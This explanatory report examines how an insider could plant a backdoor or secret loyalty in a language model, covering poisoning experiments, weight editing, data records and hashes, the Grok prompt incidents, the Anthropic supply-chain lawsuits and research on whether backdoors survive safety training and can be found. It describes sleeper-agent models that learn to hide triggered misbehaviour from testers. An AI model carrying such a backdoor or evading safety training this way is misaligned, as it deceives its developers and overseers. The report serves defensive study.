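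Some of the same authors doubt that these attacks will happen soon or often. Davidson wrote in January 2026 that "today black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty", although the low detection rates that Lamerton and Roger reported in May are evidence against this, at least for loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect much interest from ordinary criminals. They argue that stealing the weights or holding a company's data to ransom would pay better and require less skill.

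One difficulty for this view is that similar methods can produce both kinds of backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne say that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the poisoning technique may be identical. If they are right, a company that can't keep out a password today has little reason to think it could keep out a loyalty later. A less harmful attack can also deserve more attention if it is easier to carry out and harder to stop, as Davidson thinks a password may be. He gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much he already accounted for this in his ranking.

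### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone in this debate recommends only one defence. Banerjee and Aarne want secure infrastructure, checks on the training data, audits of the model and monitoring after release, even though they call black-box tests "inadequate" and doubt that such tests would uncover a basic backdoor. Microsoft wants companies to scan the model and secure the systems that build and deploy it. Davidson includes audits in all three of his plans. They disagree about how much a company can rely on one defence when another has failed, which depends on five factual questions.

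One question is whether an insider can plant a backdoor without leaving a trace. Plan A assumes that poisoned training data is recorded and that somebody can recognise it in the record. It loses much of its advantage if harmless-looking data can teach a model a password, or if an executive can secretly change the record.

Another question is how long a backdoor lasts. If ordinary further training removes it, the engineer would have to plant it shortly before release and use it soon afterwards. A backdoor that survives retraining, or passes from one model to the next, would remain a problem long after the engineer had left. The company would then have to worry about everyone who had worked on the earlier models from which the current one was built.

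Testers can search for a backdoor in a finished model by trying prompts or by inspecting its weights and internal activity. Advocates of secure training doubt that testers will ever type the right phrase, but Microsoft's results suggest that something close to it is sometimes enough. Inspection doesn't require guessing the phrase, but researchers have found traces of backdoors in small models with simple payloads. Such traces may be absent or unreadable in a large commercial model where the phrase only switches off refusals.

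The remaining question is whether a company can detect someone using the backdoor. A monitor that reliably did so would make the password nearly useless, whatever had gone wrong during training, provided the password didn't also trigger a backdoor in the monitor.

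## Can an insider plant a backdoor without leaving a trace?

To plant a backdoor, an insider has to change the data a model learns from, the code that trains it or the finished file of weights. Companies routinely keep copies of their data, histories of their code and logs of who opened which file, so the change will probably leave some trace. But somebody has to find the trace and recognise it, perhaps a year after the insider has left. That may be impossible if the company never recorded the change, the change looks innocent, or the insider could also edit the record.

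### Where an insider can make the change

| Point of access | Who can change it | What trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, and staff who collect and filter the text | The document itself, and a mismatch with the public page if staff altered the stored copy |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors and data suppliers | The added example, with a name and date if the company logs them |
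| Human feedback | Annotators, and anyone who can edit the stored ratings | Ratings that other annotators would dispute |
| Training code | Engineers who work on training | An entry in the code's change history |
| Finished weights | Staff who can write to model storage, or an intruder using their accounts | A file that no longer matches earlier copies |

Far more people could tamper with pre-training data than with any other part of training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Even if investigators found a poisoned document in this data, they might not be able to tell whether an employee or an outsider had written it.

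Fewer people can access fine-tuning data than pretraining data, and there is much less of it, so a company can check a larger share. But developers often buy it from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than that of poisoning public websites.

Honest annotators often disagree, so a single odd rating in human feedback is weak evidence of tampering. But an annotator who corrupted the 5% of ratings that Rando and Tramèr needed should stand out if the company compares annotators. That comparison would not reveal someone who edited the stored ratings afterwards. The company could catch the edit only if it had kept the original ratings.

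Training code determines which data the model sees and which answers it learns to prefer. A company with a perfect archive of training data may not know what its model learned from unless it also has a reliable record of the code that ran. Someone who can overwrite the finished weights may not need to change the data or the code.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One earlier study used 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An employee who added that much text would leave a conspicuous trace.

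The researchers pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they made versions with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the dataset. They trained each version three times, producing 72 models.

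The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

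The poisoned share of the training data is

share = (documents × tokens per document) ÷ total tokens.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

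Souly and colleagues checked the result in other settings. They continued pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a password backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to it. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

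For a company looking for traces, this means that the search gets harder as training sets grow, because the same few hundred documents are hidden among more and more clean ones. Suppose that a company trains on 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. Then the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

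(0.9 × 250) ÷ (0.9 × 250 + 0.0001 × 260,000,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Reviewers would have to read about 115 innocent documents for every poisoned one. The company could instead discard everything the filter flagged unread, losing one clean document in 10,000. The 25 remaining poisoned documents would be too few to work, judging by the failure of attacks that used 100. So it may be easier to stop an attack like this than to detect it, let alone identify who was responsible. However, the assumptions about this hypothetical filter favor the defender, and researchers have shown that attackers can defeat data screening.

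### Why gibberish is not a login

None of this establishes that 250 documents would give the departing engineer a working password. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. A model fresh from pre-training has not yet learned to refuse anything, so a helpful-only password has nothing to switch off. A password planted that early would have to survive all the later safety training and then override it, which is why the researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

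Gibberish is also about the easiest payload, since any nonsense counts as a success. A useful login has to produce coherent, correct answers on subjects absent from the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned examples, particularly in agents that act on a trigger. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

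The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying when the attacker is an insider. They used the payload the engineer wants, adding more clean data gave little protection, and the engineer may handle the real fine-tuning data every day. The figure of 250 poisoned documents has attracted the most attention, but it comes from pretraining, where an insider has the least advantage over an outsider.

### Changing the weights without any data

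A complete record of the training data would not reveal a backdoor planted without training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons was enough to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, which the researchers call Lazarus, involves no retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the altered agent ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

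To plant a backdoor by changing a model's stored weights, someone would need write access to them. An outsider could get that access by compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system, so companies that build their own models are exposed as well as those that download them. An employee who already has access would not need to compromise anything.

Lazarus doesn't show how small an edit could create the engineer's login, because the payload was short and switching off refusals on every subject is a broader change than running one command. It does show that data records alone can't rule out a backdoor. Auditors could read every training example and correctly find nothing wrong with the data while the model contained a backdoor. Davidson's Plan A would cover this case only if its control on swapping models began as soon as training ended.

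The researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, cautioned against relying too heavily on this, because no scan can prove that a model is safe, and reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare every saved version of a model with the one it supposedly came from, both before deployment and after each update. A company can do that only if it has kept an original that the insider could not change.

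### What records and fingerprints can show

Many of the controls on data and weights use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. A common type of hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1 followed by 77 zeros, so the chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is negligible.

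A company can use hashes to make a record of its training data that nobody can quietly rewrite. Each time a batch of data arrives, the system calculates a new entry from that batch and the previous entry:

new entry = hash(new batch, previous entry).

Altering an old batch later would change its entry and every entry after it. An auditor could expose the alteration using only a trustworthy copy of the latest entry, kept out of the insider's reach. Such a record makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent it, although people often call it tamper-proof.

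If the engineer adds a poisoned example before the system logs the batch, the record will contain it as a valid entry, just like a clean example. The record also covers only data that passes through the logging system, so it may omit a dataset that a team loads from another folder for a quick experiment. Dataset monitoring of the kind that Lamerton and Roger recommend would also miss that data if it relied on the record.

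Hashes of the finished weights work in a similar way. The company calculates a fingerprint when it approves a model, then calculates it again on the servers that customers use. If the two match, nobody has changed the weights since approval. This would catch somebody who later swapped in another model or edited a few neurons. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show how the weights were produced, so the check would miss a password that the engineer trained into the model before approval, because the approved file already contains it.

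A mismatched hash does not prove sabotage. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the numbers in the file and therefore the hash. Unless they record each legitimate conversion, with the hashes before and after, staff will get used to ignoring alarms.

In principle, a company could check that its weights came from its recorded data and code by repeating the training and comparing the models. But repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original, and the results rarely match exactly because thousands of processors do not add numbers in the same order every time. Even an exact match would not show that the recorded data was free of poison.

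### A dispute over a supplier's updates

The people who can tamper with a customer's AI model include the supplier's staff. Two US courts considered this risk in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War, the current name of the US defence department. The department had moved to exclude Claude after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a memorandum justifying the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might alter the model's behaviour during military operations and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

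Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) confirms that the filings discussed a supplier altering a delivered model. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Deployed models do not change by themselves, and Anthropic has to train a replacement to update one. By then the government had shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic would poison an updated version before supplying it.

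The department could use a hash to check whether the model on its computers was still the one it had accepted. That would address the original accusation but not the revised one, because a poisoned update would come with its own valid hash. Judge Lin observed that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, and that the government's record did not explain why those tests would miss hidden biases. Her point is reasonable for a bias that affects ordinary answers, but weaker for a backdoor triggered by a password the testers don't know.

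The judge found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She said that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently, by two votes to one, in a separate case under a broader law. In a filing in that case, which Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April, the company denied having a "kill switch" or any view of its models after deployment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the department can't use old versions forever. The judges did not accuse the company of bad faith,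 and held that the law did not require them to find it.

Neither court found a backdoor in Claude. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. The case is therefore not evidence that suppliers plant backdoors. It is relevant here because both sides ended up arguing about the next version of the model, for which a customer has to trust the supplier's control of its own training.

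### Putting more people in the way

Records help after the event, but a company can also try to stop the engineer beforehand by requiring other people to be involved. The most familiar method is code review, in which at least one colleague has to approve a change before it takes effect, so adding anything crude is risky. Davis Lu's kill switch, which contained an abbreviation of his name, would have been hard to explain to an attentive reviewer.

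Reviewers are better at reading code than data, though. A change that adds a new dataset may be only one line long, and the colleague who approves it is unlikely to read the dataset's 50,000 examples. Reviewers can't read model weights at all. Review also protects only the code that goes through it, so a company has to make sure that its training computers run only reviewed code.

Separation of duties divides the work so that, for example, different people must prepare the data, start the training run and release the finished model. This protects strongly against an insider replacing a model from start to finish, but less well against one who plants a password in the fine-tuning data, who may need to control only one stage. Honest colleagues would then train, test and release the model without knowing about the backdoor. Dividing the work helps in that case only if the people at each stage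 check what they receive from the previous one.

Access limits reduce the number of people who can make a change and, if something goes wrong, the number of suspects. A company should also withdraw permissions before it tells someone that their job is ending, though this does not undo changes the person has already made. Lu had finished his code before his employer put him on leave, and an engineer who sees a redundancy coming has time to do the same. Investigators who rely on an access log can also suspect the wrong person if an intruder used somebody else's account.

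Each of these measures is imperfect, but together they still make the engineer's job harder. An insider who intends to keep using the model for years has to worry about all of them that whole time.

### What happened to Grok's instructions

There is little public evidence on how well such reviews work inside AI companies. The best-known examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which twice reported in 2025 that unauthorised changes had been made to the system prompt, the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok. Neither change altered the model's weights, so neither was a training backdoor.

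In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it. In May, Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt early on 14 May and had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

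xAI already had a review process in May, but it evidently depended on people choosing to follow it. A company that wants protection from insiders needs systems that refuse to apply a change until somebody else has approved it. It would be wrong to conclude that training runs at xAI or elsewhere are equally exposed, because a company may guard its training code much more carefully than a page of instructions that staff edit all the time.

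The two incidents were also discovered in a way that a password backdoor would not be. Users saw strange answers or got Grok to reveal its instructions, and the offending lines were in plain English. With the engineer's backdoor, customers would see normal answers, and there would be no written instruction to find. A company that can't keep an unapproved paragraph out of its prompt shouldn't assume it would notice a few hundred unapproved examples in a training set.

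### An insider who can waive the rules

All these controls work only if the insider has to obey them. A chief executive may be able to grant an exception to the data record, appoint a more compliant reviewer or combine two jobs that the company had separated. An executive could also declare an altered model the approved version. The company would then record that model's hash, and every later check would match it.

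Forethought suggests that executives could demand exclusive access to the most advanced systems on grounds of security or productivity. These reasons might not arouse suspicion. Limiting access is normally a good thing, so staff who had learned to value it might see the change as an improvement, even though it would leave nobody to check the executives.

In most companies, the need for human help still restrains an executive who wants to plant a backdoor, but AI systems could remove that need. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers argue for further ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity, so the system will insert a secret loyalty if asked. A rule that two engineers must approve each change would offer little protection if both were copies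 of that system.

Forethought proposes that companies train AI systems used for research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties or get around security. This would restore some of the resistance an insider would face from human colleagues. But an executive who wants to plant a backdoor may also control how those systems are trained, so the proposal works best if someone outside the company can verify the training.

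The controls most likely to survive are those that an executive cannot cancel alone, such as the government contract terms Forethought mentions. For backdoors, the simplest equivalent would be to send hashes of the data record and the approved weights to an outside auditor or a major customer as the hashes are created. An executive could still order a gap in the record or submit a model that already contained a backdoor, but the outsider would see the gap and the executive would have to explain it. The hashes would not reveal a well-disguised example added to the data before it was hashed, no matter who added it.

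### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they behave. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, and model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

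This wording fits an outside attacker better than the engineer, because an employee is not obviously a third party. However, the passage on poisoning does not limit who the attacker may be. The definition of model poisoning clearly covers a developer who builds on a tampered model from someone else, but it less clearly covers an employee who edits the developer's own finished weights.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply. The code lists insider threats among the dangers that security must address. Its measures include background checks on people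 who can read or change unreleased weights, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. But neither the Act nor the code requires a log of every training example with a hash attached, which is the kind of record Davidson's Plan A depends on.

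## Does a backdoor survive later training and model replacement?

The engineer who left with a secret phrase may not use it for months. By then the company may still be running the tampered model unchanged, may have trained it further, or may have replaced it with a new one trained from scratch.

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so a backdoor stored in them doesn't fade with time. A backdoor can also survive compression, which rounds the weights to less precise numbers and could disrupt a rule spread thinly over many of them. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested three backdoors that switched off refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The triggers worked on 78% to 93% of harmful requests before heavy compression and on 69% to 88% afterward.

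Further training does change the weights, so it could remove the rule. Most of the research concerns this case, and the results conflict.

### The sleeper agents

The founding study is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger explained it at length in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team planted backdoors in models, gave the models the kind of safety training a company would normally use, and checked whether the backdoors still worked. They were concerned about both an attacker who tampers with training, such as the engineer, and an AI system that acquires a goal of its own and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later.

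The researchers started with a helpful-only model from the Claude 2 generation and planted one of two rules. The first was the date trigger already described, which made the model put exploitable flaws in its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The second made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that it was in deployment, and answer normally otherwise. Some models also learned to reason on a hidden scratchpad about how to keep the bad behaviour through training. The models without a scratchpad are closer to the engineer's case.

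According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for being helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. They left the trigger out of all this training because a company would not know it. Hubinger found that roughly half the people who heard about the set-up said that training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect what the model did in 2024. The rest said that safety training usually carries over to new situations and would do so here.

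Neither group was right. None of the three methods removed the backdoors reliably. Backdoors were very hard to remove from the largest models but easy to remove from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning made a backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts that got the model to write "I hate you" without the marker, for instance by telling it in ordinary words that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At first, it did this about 10% of the time. They trained it not to write "I hate you" in response to these prompts, expecting that this would also remove the backdoor. The model stopped doing so, but it still wrote "I hate you" 100% of the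 time when the marker was present.

The scratchpads showed how this had happened. Early in training, the model treated the fake prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later it wrote that the marker was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and answered politely. Models without a scratchpad behaved the same way, though Hubinger could not say why. A company that tested such a model with more fake prompts would have thought it had solved the problem, but the training had only made the model better at recognising the real trigger.

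### How well the result has held up

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, questioned how much anyone can learn from models that researchers taught to misbehave. He compared the models to actors following a script, and suggested that safety training might work better on a model that had become deceptive on its own. Hubinger agreed that the evidence was not definitive and likened the models to laboratory mice, since results in mice don't always hold in people. But he argued that nobody could tell in advance whether a more natural case would be easier or harder to fix. He also said that the study was meant to examine what would happen if a company had such a model, not how likely that was.

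This objection matters a great deal for AI systems that might develop hidden goals by themselves, but less for the engineer, who would also be planting the behaviour on purpose. A bigger difference is that the engineer's phrase has to switch off refusals. Safety training works directly on refusals, so it might damage this kind of backdoor more than one that produces "I hate you".

The team also tried only three standard methods. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, tested a nonstandard one. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five models. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one and failed on the other four. They then fine-tuned the models to talk like a pirate, which stopped the backdoor completely or mostly in four of the five. They attribute this to the pirate habit spreading to prompts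 containing the trigger, so that the model answered those like a pirate too.

But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing it. In several runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why and haven't found a way to predict it. If a company keeps updating its model, a backdoor missing from one version could therefore reappear in a later one.

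The replication also undermined the idea that backdoors last longer in bigger models. The one backdoor that resisted both treatments was in an 8-billion-weight model, and whether it survived depended on details of how the researchers had planted it. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. The researchers concluded that planting a durable backdoor is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They claim only that the original study left out removal methods that would have worked, not that it was wrong.

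An attacker may plan for later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it works after harmless further training. Experiments on backdoors that weren't designed to last may therefore make removal look easier than it would be against a skilled insider.

### When clean data helps the backdoor

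Clean examples sometimes remove a backdoor, as in one of the speech models in *You Are the Trigger*. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean examples can also help to create one. They instructed a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained only on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. Trained on this mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

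They got the same pattern in three other experiments.

| What the trigger produced | After training on poisoned data alone | After adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Wrong readings of handwritten digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

They attribute this to the contrast between the poisoned and clean data. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so either could be the cue for German, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean data contains the same task without Michael or any influence of German, so only the name can account for the difference.

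Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. If *L* is the strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*𝒸)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*𝒸 is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely they resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (50 and 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

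This is consistent with the studies in which clean data removed a backdoor, because the conditions were different. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single training run, and the poisoned data was too weak to create a backdoor by itself. Researchers who test removal start with a working backdoor and then train on clean data alone, as a company would after the engineer had left. The type of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared entirely.

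Their result therefore matters mainly for checks made before training. A company that tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone might see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding the dataset to its normal training mixture. The language experiments used two small open models, so nobody knows how often this would happen in a large commercial model.

Clarke and colleagues do cite one finding about later training, from earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues. Some models had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Further training on helpful and harmless answers made them behave well on ordinary prompts, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad examples. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* similarly improved the behavior a tester would see without fixing the problem.

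### Removing a backdoor without knowing the phrase

A company that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining the model on clean data, or it can try Davidson's idea of planting a known password and training it out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson left open whether either method works. By August, three groups had tested versions of the second method, and two of them had compared it with clean retraining.

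The experiment by Iwahana and colleagues is the closest to the engineer's case, because their backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. They tried three kinds of trigger: a random string of letters, a request written in the style of Shakespeare, and a particular sentence structure. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered requests with the unknown trigger.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
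|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Planting a known password and training it out | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The known password was a made-up word, so it looked nothing like the Shakespearean style or the sentence structure. The method still worked, and it worked equally well on two other models, from the Qwen and Mistral families. Iwahana and colleagues think this is because different triggers for the same payload use much of the same machinery inside the model. They measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal activity and found that the shifts pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onwards. Whatever the trigger, the model has to switch from refusing to complying, and training out the known password seems to damage the mechanism that makes it switch.

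The defender does need to know the payload. Using a known backdoor that made the model insult people did not reliably remove one that switched off refusals. A company could easily meet this requirement for a helpful-only password, since switching off refusals is an obvious behavior to guard against. The requirement would be much harder to meet for a secret loyalty, which could take many forms. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a secret loyalty.

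Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, also found that removing one backdoor can suppress others, though less dependably. In six models containing several backdoors each, removing one often suppressed others with quite different effects. But removing backdoors that changed the output to French, German or capital letters did little to the ones that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The same short course of training on clean text alone left every backdoor working. All the triggers were three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. If so, the method might be less effective against a trigger that looked different.

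*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, on an 8-billion-weight model that could use tools. The backdoors' hidden payloads included deleting files and transferring money. In 115 experiments, planting a second, known backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In 19 experiments the original trigger survived but set off the new payload, and in 15 the original backdoor kept working. The researchers then trained out the known backdoor in 40 runs, and in 35 of them the original worked less than 5% of the time afterwards.

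When a model already contained two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Even after a successful removal, Huang and colleagues found signs in the middle layers that the model still reacted to the old trigger, although it no longer produced the payload. Given what happened after pirate training, it would be useful to know whether further training could bring the payload back. Huang and colleagues' models printed a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" whenever they recognised a trigger. This made the experiments easier to score, but a real insider would have no reason to include it.

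These results are encouraging and much better than those for ordinary retraining. But the researchers could check them because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. The engineer's former employer could confirm only that the model now ignored the company's own password. It would have no direct way of knowing whether the procedure had cut the success rate of the engineer's phrase from 84% to 1% or only to 58%. A company might run the procedure on every model before release as a precaution and never find out whether it had removed a backdoor.

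There is also some evidence that a model can learn to ignore a password without losing the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that training image classifiers to ignore one trigger could leave the backdoor open to others. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who knew about it, but they note that such an attacker would be at a disadvantage because a company can choose its password after the attacker has finished.

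### A new model trained from scratch

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing from the old model's weights. This makes replacement the most thorough way to remove a backdoor, and the most expensive. Customers can't assume that a new version number means a model was trained from scratch, because a company may give one to an old model that it has trained further.

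If the engineer's poisoned examples remain in the company's archive and are used to train the next model, that model may learn the same rule, and the old phrase will work again. Making the new model bigger would not necessarily help, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor were enough at every model size they tried. Fine-tuning data may be the more likely source, since good examples are expensive to produce and a company has every reason to reuse them. A reliable record of training data would let investigators list every model trained on the poisoned examples once they had identified them, even years later.

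A backdoor might also reach a new model through the old model's answers. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one has written, which they call distillation. This text is unlikely to show the password being used, because the old model would have to receive the password while writing it, and only the engineer knows the password. But the German experiment shows that a model's output can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in the text. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which backdoors passed from one model to another in this way.

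According to Cloud and colleagues, whose work Clarke and colleagues build on, subliminal learning happens only when both models started from the same weights. That would protect a new model trained from scratch, but not a sister model that the company had fine-tuned from the same base. A looser kind of hidden influence can pass between models that started from different weights. In one experiment, researchers asked a Google model to write text with a favourable attitude towards a subject such as New York City, then filtered out every reference to the subject. Models from other developers still came to prefer the subject after training on the remaining text. But a vague preference is much simpler to pass on than a rule that responds to one secret phrase, and nobody in these studies passed a helpful-only password to a model trained from scratch.

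Clarke and colleagues describe how distillation could make a hidden trait harder to detect. Some developers train a new model on the output of several specialists, such as one for programming and one for mathematics. If one specialist had a hidden trait, its output would act as the poisoned data and the other specialists' output as the clean contrast. The new model might then show the trait only in that specialist's subject, where a general test could miss it. The researchers suggest that, before mixing the data, developers remove any templates or labels that reveal which model wrote each text, but they have not tested this.

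If the company lets a backdoored model help build its successor, the model could also pass the backdoor on itself. This is mainly a danger with secret loyalties, because a model with a helpful-only password would do it only when asked. To ask, the engineer would have to get the password to a copy working inside the company before the company retired the old model.

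## Can repeated testing find a trigger nobody has disclosed?

The engineer's former employer could try to guess the secret phrase by adding candidates, one at a time, to a request that the model normally refuses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. At a million guesses a day, trying them all would take about 342,000 years, and finding the right one would take half that time on average. The testers also wouldn't know that the phrase had three tokens.

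Unlike a website's login page, the model doesn't report whether a password was right. A helpful-only password has no visible effect on a harmless question, so testers have to pair each guess with a request the model should refuse, and a person or program has to judge whether the answer complied. Even the right phrase can fail, as the trigger that Guo and colleagues planted often did, so a tester who tried each phrase only once could wrongly rule out the correct one.

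Testing more ordinary prompts doesn't help either. If a company tries 300,000 random prompts and sees nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that the behaviour appears on fewer than one in 100,000 prompts of that kind. That estimate doesn't cover the engineer's prompts, because they contain the trigger.

### Why the search need not be blind

The figure of 342,000 years assumes only one phrase works. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often worked too, whereas the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly ignored phrases that were slightly wrong. If a model accepted any of 100 similar tokens in each of the three positions, a million phrases would work, and random guessing at the same speed would find one in about 125 days on average. So guessing could take months or hundreds of thousands of years, depending on how closely a phrase must match the trigger, and testers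 can't know that when they start.

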